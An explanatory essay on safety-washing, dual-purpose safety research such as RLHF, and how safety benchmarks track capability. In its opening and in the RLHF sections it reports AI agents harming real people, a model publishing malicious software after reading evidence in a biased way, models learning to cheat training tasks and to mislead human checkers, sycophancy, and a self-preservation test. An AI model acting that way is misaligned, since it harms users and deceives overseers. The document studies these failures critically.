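Correcting a mistake promptly once it comes to light limits the damage. In 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

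Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of its models' behavior. In July, based on the models' written reasoning, it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It later reran the most worrying case, in which a model called Mythos 5 had published malicious software, after editing the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what they believed. The correction is better evidence of good faith than the July post, because the new explanation reflects worse on Anthropic's product.

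### When a mistake stops being honest

People don't have to give up a well-supported belief at the first sign of trouble. Suppose the "safest yet" company starts out 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that its new agent deletes fewer files than the old one. A customer then reports a deletion of a kind that is four times as likely if the new agent is worse. The odds fall to 9 to 4, so the company should still be about 69% sure. A second, independent report of the same kind should lower the odds to 9 to 16, or 36%, and a third should lower them to 9 to 64, or about 12%.

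A company that started out 99% sure could reasonably keep its view for longer, and would drop below even odds only with the fourth report. So honest people can disagree for a while about when to abandon the view. But they can't honestly reset their confidence to 90% after each report on the grounds that one report proves little, because a company that did this could defend each dismissal and still never change its mind.

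People can give false reassurance without intending to. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training tasks, such as ways for a model to cheat. It found that human reviewers had in some cases wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may be right to doubt the next one, but doubting the tenth warning about the same task is much harder to justify if the reviewer knows about the other nine. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

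A mistake that began honestly can continue for other reasons. If the company reproduces the deletions itself but leaves "our safest yet" on its website, it is now deceiving its customers. If it holds customers' complaints to a far higher standard of proof than its own successful tests, it is engaging in motivated reasoning. If the support staff know about the deletions but nobody tells the people who write the announcements, the problem is decoupling.

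How long the company may take to investigate the reports depends mainly on how quickly it could check them and how much harm customers might suffer in the meantime. Reproducing a file deletion might take an afternoon, so a month-long investigation would be hard to excuse. A subtle change in how a model reasons could take months to understand, even with sincere effort. In either case, the company can tell customers about the reports on the first day and advise them to keep their backups.

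## Legitimate work that serves both safety and capability

Dual-purpose work advances safety along with capabilities or product quality. The company that trained its agent to ask before deleting anything did this kind of work and had nothing to correct. Its customers lost fewer files, and it sold more agents. Dual-purpose work is common because customers dislike many of the things that worry safety researchers, such as agents that wipe folders or make up facts.

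Some safety work makes products worse. "Machine unlearning" suppresses a model's abilities in a high-risk field, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that this makes models safer but sacrifices some good uses of those abilities. Other work hardly affects competition, and the previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. OpenAI's "safe completions" have more commercial value. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for being both safe and helpful, so that it gives as much help as it safely can with a borderline request. Customers should get fewer pointless refusals, and someone posing as a student should get less usable detail about weapons.

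Safety work that benefits a company commercially can still be sincere. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors push companies towards safety more than ethics does, and gives the example of cybersecurity, where a large industry grew up once breaches became expensive. A researcher who cares only about safety also has a reason to want methods that sell, because methods protect people only if companies adopt them. But a company that didn't care about risk would do profitable safety work too, so such work is weak evidence of good motives.

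### Three questions to ask about a project

Safety work that also improves capability should reduce a named risk, such as agents deleting files without permission, which outsiders can measure by counting the files. Suppose a company doubles its agent's speed and calls this safety work because faster agents will help humanity solve its problems sooner. If nobody at the company can say which kind of accident the extra speed prevents, the company has done capabilities work and labeled it safety.

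How much credit a safety team deserves depends partly on whether somebody would have done the same work anyway for profit. If customers were already threatening to leave over lost files, a product team would probably have fixed the agent within months. The safety team's fix still protects people, but the team can take credit only for providing that protection a few months sooner. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns funders that work close to what AI companies already have an incentive to do may often have little impact.

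A sincere team can easily misjudge whether its work helps safety more than it speeds up the danger. For example, a bank might trust its accounts to an agent that asks before acting, and the bank's money then helps pay for a more powerful model. Researchers can try to measure differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains would bring anyway, but no benchmark measures the effect of the bank's money.

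### How human feedback went from robots to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It is the most argued-over case of dual-purpose work.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the difficulty of writing down a goal such as "scramble an egg" as a formula. A system trained on a rough formula may satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted, and they linked this to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

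1. The system tries things out, and people watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human time. They credited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and presented their contribution as making it work for much more complex behaviour. That was useful to anyone building AI, regardless of their views on risk.

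OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were much better at following users' instructions. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where answers should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

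InstructGPT's other safety results were weaker. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

The extra training brought large commercial gains. It used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it did more for helpfulness than making a model 100 times larger. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who used its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed that November, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says RLHF was crucial to that launch because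 earlier chatbots were often offensive and ChatGPT was polite.

### Christiano and the critics

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same parts. As for speeding up AI, he thought companies would have adopted RLHF or some cruder substitute once it was profitable. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also said that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment.

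One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only on good sample dialogues would have done about as well, because much of the excitement came from an easy interface and a public that hadn't noticed how good the models already were. By the end of the exchange, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates were based on intuition, and the two disagreed less than their tone suggested.

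Within weeks, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was often hostile to its users. The critic took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF couldn't be sold. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another user's guess. A commenter pointed out that Sydney had faults that older models trained without RLHF didn't have, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

Nielsen objects more broadly that alignment research of this kind is "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because it makes their products acceptable. He argues that it reduces some risks but also hastens the arrival of systems powerful enough to help people build terrible weapons, and that less scrupulous developers can reuse the techniques. Safety work that markets don't pay for, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, stays undersupplied. This is a good argument against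 treating alignment as sufficient. It is less persuasive as an argument that RLHF did harm, because that depends on how much sooner the dangerous systems will arrive, which Nielsen doesn't estimate.

Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because people can only reward what looks good to them. Christiano agreed that some things look fine but are bad. He answered that researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF would make realistic failures easier to produce and study.

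### What later evidence has added

The critics were largely right about hidden problems. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF made answers more convincing but no more correct. People checking the models' programs misjudged them 31.3% of the time before RLHF and 45.7% after it. The models' wrong answers misled people far less often when the experimenters used a more accurate reward.

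Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. By its account, the main reward had limited the flattery until the new changes weakened that reward's influence, so the problem was partly whose ratings the company used and how much weight it gave them.

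*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. In the paper's idealised setup, training with strength β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. The model then agrees about 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. Raters' small preference for agreement can therefore become a large one in the model. The paper also derives a penalty for agreement that stops training from making the problem worse.

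These findings also support part of Christiano's case. Researchers found the fault by building the systems and studying them, as he had predicted, and they now have a proposed remedy. They have made much less progress on the dispute about the race, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without RLHF.

### When the same project is good or bad

Suppose a safety team invents a training method that will prevent 60 serious accidents. The method also makes agents easier to sell, and the extra revenue causes a more dangerous generation of models to arrive ten weeks earlier. Each week of earlier arrival leads to ten more accidents. Whether the project does more good than harm depends on how much of the speed-up competitors would have caused anyway.

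| Share of the speed-up that would have happened anyway | Weeks the project adds | Accidents caused | Accidents prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 60 | 50 fewer accidents |
| 40% | 6 | 60 | 60 | No change |
| 20% | 8 | 80 | 60 | 20 more accidents |

The table overstates the project's value if competitors would also have produced some of its safety benefit. One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good.

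This reply works only if competitors would have produced a sufficiently smaller share of the project's safety benefit than of its speed-up. If they would have produced the same share of both, the project still does net harm. At 90%, it prevents six accidents and causes ten. At 20%, it prevents 48 and causes 80.

That is roughly what Christiano claims for RLHF. Without it, companies would have found some other way to make chatbots agreeable, perhaps a cruder one, and safety researchers would have had less time to find its faults and build on it. This seems a plausible reason to have attempted the work, though it can't settle whether the work did more good than harm.

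### Naming both benefits

An honest description of dual-purpose work includes both benefits and the main uncertainty. For the project in the table, it might read: "Our method should prevent about 60 serious accidents. It also makes agents easier to sell, so more dangerous models could arrive up to ten weeks sooner. We don't know how much of that would have happened anyway."

Ouyang and colleagues came fairly close to this standard. They reported the gain in helpfulness as prominently as the gain in truthfulness, admitted that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. OpenAI gave similar warnings in its announcement and described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. But neither the announcement nor the paper's discussion of broader impacts mentioned that a much more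 sellable model might speed up competition, a concern that became the critics' main complaint a year later.

Now suppose the team applies to a safety funder and writes only, "Our method should prevent about 60 serious accidents." The method and evidence are the same, and the sentence is true, but the funder will credit the project with 60 fewer accidents when the right figure may be 50 fewer, or 20 more. The application overstates how much the work helps safety, so it is safety-washing in the broad sense, whether or not the team meant to mislead anyone.

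A company that mentions only the commercial benefit of its safety work isn't safety-washing, but it can still do damage. If it tells staff only that customers like an agent that asks before deleting files, a product manager may remove the questions once customers find them annoying.

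## Should intent define safety-washing?

A team can tell a safety funder only about its project's good effects without meaning to mislead anyone. In August 2025, LessWrong users argued over whether sincere researchers can be guilty of safety-washing. Under an intent-based definition, they can't, because safety-washing requires an aim to mislead. An incentive-based definition requires only that the benefit to the claimant explains a claim or piece of work better than concern about risk does. The dispute included a defence of each definition and a third view, that critics who think some research is bad should say so without discussing motives.

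### Two papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds and mentors people for several months of safety research. When the program began, Anthropic said it aimed for every fellow to produce an AI safety research paper. About a week before the 17 August 2025 application deadline, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment stress-testing, encouraged people on LessWrong to apply. He praised the fellows' research and said the program was probably Anthropic's main source of recruits for safety jobs.

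A critic replied that two of the program's papers weren't mainly about safety. One of them, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. More thinking usually helps, but the paper found problems on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. It found the same pattern in a test of self-preservation, a long-standing worry in AI safety, but the critic thought the rest of the paper had little to do with safety.

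*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a way to train a model on tasks without giving it the right answers. The model searches for a set of answers in which each one is easy to predict from the others. If it were marking 100 sums as right or wrong, for example, each mark should be easy to predict from the other 99. According to the abstract, the method can improve the training of frontier models, and the critic thought few kinds of research could do more for capabilities.

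The paper also tested whether the method made models more truthful, helpful and harmless, but the critic didn't think the tests measured those things. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, so a model can score better by knowing more, without being more honest. Alpaca consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, and gives a model little chance to be harmful. The critic also didn't accept that the method helps people supervise AI systems on work too hard for people to judge. The method makes a model's answers agree with each other, but a model with bad goals can also give consistent answers.

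Another commenter defended the paper on this point, arguing that correct answers to hard tasks are expensive to collect and that a model trained on unreliable answers may learn to exploit their errors. A method that needs no supplied answers avoids both problems. But it makes models safe as well as capable only if good behaviour on easy tasks extends naturally to hard ones and the method finds that extension. The commenter called both assumptions sketchy but the whole argument fairly plausible. So people could disagree about whether this was safety research without questioning anyone's motives.

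Thomas Kwa wasn't troubled by a program in which one project in six turned out not to be mainly about safety and another was dual-purpose, since research often goes in directions its planners didn't expect. Kwa thought fellows who had spent months on inverse scaling should still be able to publish, and added that safety-washing was a bigger problem than the occasional boost to capabilities. The critic asked whether branding capabilities research as safety research wasn't a central example of safety-washing. The critic later clarified that the researchers hadn't done it on purpose, and suggested calling it "accidental safetywashing".

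### Kwa and the accidental murder

Kwa thought that phrase was a contradiction, for roughly these reasons:

1. Safety-washing happens when a desire for good publicity leads a company to advertise its safety, while the research is missing, fake, or done mostly by people who don't care about existential risk.
2. Intent is therefore part of the definition.
3. At least four of the program's six projects were aimed at safety, and the mentors care about it.
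4. So the program isn't safety-washing, and "accidental safetywashing" makes about as much sense as "accidental first-degree murder".

Having a motive to talk about safety doesn't imply an intent to mislead. A company can want good publicity and believe its own advertising, and its researchers can be indifferent to existential risk without trying to mislead anyone about it. Kwa's definition mentions a motive for talking about safety but no aim to mislead, so it is closer to an incentive-based definition than to the intent-based one Kwa was defending.

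The comparison with murder is circular. An accidental first-degree murder sounds absurd because "first-degree murder" usually means a deliberate, planned killing, but people can kill by accident. Kwa and the critic disagreed about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate, like murder, or can be accidental, like killing.

The older word, "greenwashing", doesn't support Kwa's position much either. Vaintrob says that companies greenwash when they mislead people into thinking their products are good for the environment, and quotes Investopedia, which calls greenwashing "an attempt to capitalize" on demand for such products. An attempt is deliberate, but this is an attempt to make money, not necessarily to deceive. A hotel manager who sincerely overrates what the towel signs do for rivers, and advertises them to attract environmentally conscious guests, fits both descriptions.

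A strict requirement of intent would also reward companies for fooling themselves. Suppose two companies falsely call their agents "our safest yet", and their customers lose the same number of files. If one company knew the claim was false and the other believed it after throwing out only the unwelcome tests, only the first would be safety-washing. Extending the definition to people who don't care whether a claim is true would cover a publicist who never asks to see a test result, but not an executive who cares a great deal and has convinced herself that the claim is true.

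Kwa's third step is much stronger and doesn't depend on intent. A program whose research is mostly about safety hasn't misdescribed itself very badly. Anthropic had announced an aim, and a project or two can miss that aim without making the announcement false. As Kwa pointed out, the dual-purpose paper also openly advertised its benefit to capabilities. But this doesn't address the critic's practical complaint. Someone who joins a safety program and is offered a capabilities project may have to choose between refusing it and doing work they think is harmful, and would want to know about that possibility before applying.

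### Habryka and the cigarette scientists

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the idea that greenwashing or safety-washing needs conscious intent. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Billions of dollars reward AI companies for building more capable systems.
2. People rationalise, so this money can shape research without anyone planning it.
3. Research is safety-washing if its errors tend to be ones that benefit the company, or if the incentives explain it better than a neutral concern about risk.
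4. So critics should be free to suggest this about an AI company's safety research without having to show that anyone schemed.

The evidence from debaters and drug trials makes the second step plausible, though none of it comes from AI companies. Habryka supported that step with an analogy to scientists who worked on "cigarette safety" at big tobacco companies. He thought that anyone would be suspicious of such scientists, and that most of them had found some way to see their work as honest.

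A defender of the two papers, who knew several of their authors, didn't think the tobacco analogy fitted, because tobacco scientists hadn't usually spent years in a community of people worried about cigarettes before they took the job. If people with that background began publishing papers in favour of smoking, money might have corrupted them, but the defender thought they were quite likely just wrong, perhaps because they lived in a bubble. Habryka replied that most fellows hadn't spent years in the safety community, and that tobacco companies' statisticians had also trained under honest professors. The defender answered that the point was about the mentors, and that junior people who want a job might not stand up to a mentor they disagree with.

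That last concession matters because the program can lead to a job at Anthropic. A fellow can care about safety and still be reluctant to tell a possible future employer that the project is a bad idea.

The tobacco analogy has two other problems. First, cigarette companies are famous for lying. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the largest of them had defrauded the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Habryka said he had the self-deceiving statistician in mind rather than a few schemers at the top, but most people who hear "tobacco" will think of the schemers. Second, outside scientists could count how many smokers got lung cancer, but nobody can yet settle by counting whether the unsupervised method will help people control future AI systems. The analogy is a good reason to examine what AI companies publish about safety, but it doesn't reliably predict what that examination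 will find.

Hubinger has argued elsewhere that Anthropic was founded for explicitly altruistic reasons, while noting that he works there. Under Habryka's definition, the founders' motives would matter little even if everyone agreed they were altruistic. Founders may have good intentions, and staff may still find years later that the projects that get praised are the ones that help the product.

But part of Habryka's definition is too broad. Suppose the company that trained its agent to ask before deleting files cared only about sales. Its incentives would then explain the work better than concern about risk does, so the company would count as safety-washing even though its announcement was true and its customers lost fewer files. Dropping the second half of Habryka's third step solves this. Safety-washing would then require an error that benefits the company and that its incentives help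 explain. This version excludes the company with the profitable fix and the careful company whose mistake had nothing to do with its interests, but it still includes the one that convinced itself of a false claim.

### Checking what the incentives explain

Habryka admitted that his definition is hard to apply, because people can deceive themselves deeply. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that it is also hard to say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach, whereas people can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how it treats its animals. If people can't agree on which research is mistaken, they can hardly determine what caused the mistake.

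Intent is probably impossible to determine from a single paper. The paper on the unsupervised method would look the same whether the researchers chose the topic because they thought it would help with oversight, because they thought the company would like it, or for both reasons.

Detecting the influence of incentives is more feasible with many cases. Suppose outsiders find ten plain errors in a company's safety reports, such as wrong sums or misdescribed tests, and nine of them make its models look safer. If errors were equally likely to go either way, nine or more out of ten would make the models look safer only about 1% of the time. The staff might have made all of them innocently, perhaps by rechecking only the numbers that looked bad. The incentive-based definition would still apply, because it depends on what pushed the errors in one direction, not on what anyone intended. The outsiders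 would have to search just as hard for errors that made the models look less safe, or the count would only reflect their own bias.

A commenter in the Fellows dispute suggested a similar check. The commenter had attended MATS, a separate mentoring program for safety researchers, and remembered several projects there that were "just capabilities". The commenter thought the share was surely lower than one in six, but didn't know whether anyone had counted. If capabilities work makes up about as large a share of independent programs as it does of Anthropic's, Anthropic's incentives probably don't explain that share.

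Six papers are far too few for this comparison. Even if only a tenth of projects at independent programs were really capabilities work, a batch of six would include at least one such project 47% of the time and at least two 11% of the time. A larger comparison is now possible. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part and that over 65% of them, or at least 130 people, have published work from the program, including *TASTE*, the study of how well people and models judge safety proposals. Researchers could mix the fellows' papers with papers from other programs, hide where each one came from, and ask experts which are mainly about safety. The experts would sometimes disagree, as people did about the unsupervised method, but hiding the source should keep their opinion of Anthropic from affecting their answers.

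A difference between the programs would still have more than one possible cause. Someone who was considering applying to the Fellows program suspected a "unilateralist's curse". When many people decide separately whether to do something risky, the ones who go ahead tend to be those who most underestimate the harm. Researchers who see how their ideas could speed up AI may stay away, which leaves the work to people who honestly don't see it. (The same commenter had noticed an urge to do work that others would respect, so incentives weren't absent either.)

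Habryka's wording covers at least part of this, because he allows the process that follows the incentives to be "distributed" across many people. A company could hire only researchers who already believe that its favourite projects are good for safety. None of them would need to distort any evidence, yet the company's research would turn out as if they had. It would then be fair to accuse the company of safety-washing, but not any of its researchers. Much of the quarrel came from confusing these two accusations. Habryka said repeatedly that he hadn't looked into the two papers and wasn't saying anything about their authors, but the person defending them thought he was attacking people they knew.

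### "This person is wrong"

The defender of the authors wanted critics to drop the word for cases like this one and talk about "bad safety research" instead. The reasoning went:

1. To call research safety-washing is to say that its authors have warped motives.
2. "This person is wrong" is a simpler explanation of the same research.
3. A more complicated explanation needs extra evidence, and there wasn't any. The people responsible had come from the safety community, and no insider had resigned to expose them.
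4. So critics should say that the research is bad and argue about that.

The appeal to simplicity works only against some versions of the charge. "The author is wrong" is simpler than "the author is wrong because of incentives" only because it leaves out the cause, and both can be true of the same paper. Suppose 100 safety papers are mistaken, 30 because of incentives and 70 for innocent reasons. "The author is wrong" is true of all 100, including those 30. The alternative to "wrong because of incentives" is "wrong for innocent reasons", which is no simpler. Which of these two is more likely depends on how often money leads researchers to make mistakes, not on simplicity.

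The argument is much better against a charge of deliberate deception, since several people would have to mislead their readers knowingly and keep doing it without anyone letting it slip. The defender thought Habryka was making that charge, and expressed astonishment on learning that anyone used "safety-washing" without alleging intent. The defender had already described bias absorbed from one's surroundings as "just another way of being wrong", and would have objected much less if a critic had said that a researcher was probably wrong and biased, with perhaps a 10% chance of intentional safety-washing.

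Habryka still objected to the phrase "personal attack". People normally expect strong evidence before anyone makes one, so the phrase raises the burden of proof for a suspicion that he thought should be routine. The defender denied that rudeness was a reason to ask for more evidence, and was happy for people to say rude things if they were true.

The misunderstanding is probably the best argument for an intent-based definition. An experienced participant in these debates took "safety-washing" to mean intentional deception. Many readers with less background will do the same, so a critic who uses the word in Habryka's sense may leave them falsely believing that the researchers meant to deceive. The critic can avoid this by adding a few words, such as "I think the company's incentives biased this" or "I think they knew".

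### Who resigned, and what they alleged

The defender argued in 2025 that if people at Anthropic were intentionally safety-washing, at least a few true believers among them would quit and speak up. To the defender's knowledge, nobody had done so, even privately. The situation has changed since then.

Habryka answered that he had talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe the situation in those terms, but who kept quiet partly because of agreements they had signed. In *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, he says he is confident, from private information he can't share, that Anthropic offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it. In the Fellows dispute, he acknowledged that Anthropic had said it didn't plan to enforce such agreements, but he thought they would intimidate people anyway. He also mentioned the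 cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where many former employees knew about reckless risk-taking but hardly any said so in public.

Habryka's account of what he heard in private conversations is weak evidence because readers can't check it. But an agreement not to criticise a company makes its former employees' silence less informative, even if the company would never sue.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). That is a grave accusation, but a company can act irresponsibly while being candid about the danger. The newsletter also reports that Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, considered current models low-risk but personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above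 10%, an estimate that cannot be called false reassurance.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He was in a better position than almost anyone to know whether the reports misled people. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and that the company replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. A broken culture could equally mean that executives lie about test results, that they believe what suits them, or that nobody carries out the policies. We can't tell which from Robinson's description or OpenAI's reply.

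The two resignations show that insiders evidently can leave and criticise their employers in public, which makes it a little more significant that these two complained of recklessness and a bad culture instead of deliberate deception. But two people are very few, and it is legally much safer to call a culture broken than to call a former colleague a liar. The argument from silence carries little weight against the incentive-based definition, because people who have sincerely rationalised their work have nothing to expose.

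### Blame, wishes and a smashed lunch

Towards the end of the dispute, a commenter suggested, half joking, that people might take the charge better if it had a name that made clear it was usually accidental, such as "safetywishing". The name fits self-deception well, because it suggests someone who wants the work to be safe and has stopped checking. But it describes only the researcher. If a sincere team overrates its method and a marketing department that knows better advertises it anyway, the company is lying, even though the team isn't. The name also doesn't fit a company that hires people with convenient opinions, since nobody there may have engaged in wishful thinking.

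Another commenter doubted that a gentler name would help, because people object to the blame and would welcome a softer word only if it cleared them. They bring up their good intentions hoping to be excused. But in the commenter's view, someone who provides respectable-looking research for a tobacco company shares responsibility for what it covers up, even if they have honestly persuaded themselves that the work is fine.

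It is reasonable to blame people for some things they didn't intend, such as misjudging a product after examining only the tests that went badly. How much blame is fair depends on what they could have noticed. A fellow a few months into a first research job, whose mentor says the project is about oversight, has far less chance to notice a problem than the mentor does. Legal standards for carelessness also depend on more than intent.

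The person who had proposed "safetywishing" thought blame was mostly useless. If you crush a stranger's food on a crowded subway without noticing, and somebody announces that they are here to hold you accountable, you will be baffled. If they say "hey, you smashed their food", you will look round, feel bad and start cleaning up. Somebody who keeps doing it may need help to work out why. The hardest person to reach would be someone paid not to look around, which is uncomfortably close to Habryka's picture of a safety researcher at an AI company.

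This is sensible advice about how to talk to people, but it doesn't settle what the word means, because an accusation can be true and still be a bad way to persuade someone. The remark that works on the subway also describes only what happened to the food. It leaves out what you intended and what you stood to gain, which is what Kwa, Habryka and the authors' defender were arguing about.

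## Should effect define safety-washing?

An effect-based definition of safety-washing judges a claim or a piece of work by what it does, whatever anyone meant or stood to gain. That avoids arguments about what people were thinking, but it leaves open which effect matters. Safety work can change how much harm AI does, and what a company says about the work can change what people believe.

### Effects on risk and effects on belief

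Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 20 files in every 1,000 jobs. Engineers bring this down to 10, and the company announces that its agent no longer deletes anything without permission. Customers are safer, but they now believe something false. Another company spends a year on a safeguard, finds that it does nothing, and publishes a paper saying so. The risk hasn't changed, but nobody is misled and other researchers can skip the idea.

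If safety-washing is defined only by its effect on risk, the second company is guilty of it and the first is not, which seems the wrong way round. Defining it only by its effect on what people believe gets both cases right, but oddly implies that a company whose absurd lie fools nobody has only attempted safety-washing.

Ren and colleagues' 2024 definition combines an effect on people's beliefs with a technique's effect on the system. In their paper, safety-washing happens when people mistake a technique for safety research although it doesn't improve safety more than it improves a system's other properties. The definition doesn't depend on motive, because in their view people can exploit confusion about what "AI safety" means "intentionally or not".

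### How to score a safety benchmark

On this definition, critics need a way to measure differential safety progress, which means they have to know how much safety comes with capability anyway. Ren and colleagues estimated this for the models of the time in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
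2. They put the tests on a common scale: standardised score = (score − average for that test) ÷ standard deviation for that test.
3. They combined each model's standardised scores, z₁ to z₁₂, into one number: capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component.
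4. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The invented example below uses five models, two general tests and three safety tests, where a higher safety score means a safer model.

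| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resists jailbreaks | Resists flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 35 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

With only two general tests whose scores rise together, both get the same weight, about 0.71. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.71 above in maths, so its capability score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1.5. The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9.

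A company that replaces model A with model E can accurately report that its model's truthfulness score has doubled, even if nobody there did any safety work. It would have to leave out the flattery test, on which model E does much worse.

### What the 2024 paper found

The capability score captured about 71% of the variation among the real chat models. Ren and colleagues decided what counted as a high correlation by looking at the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, which correlate at 0.815. The general AI tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 0.40 as low.

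By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 0.787 |
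| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.332 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common measures of alignment, but they worked much like general tests of ability. The weapons result is negative because a model that is better at biology is also better at dangerous biology.

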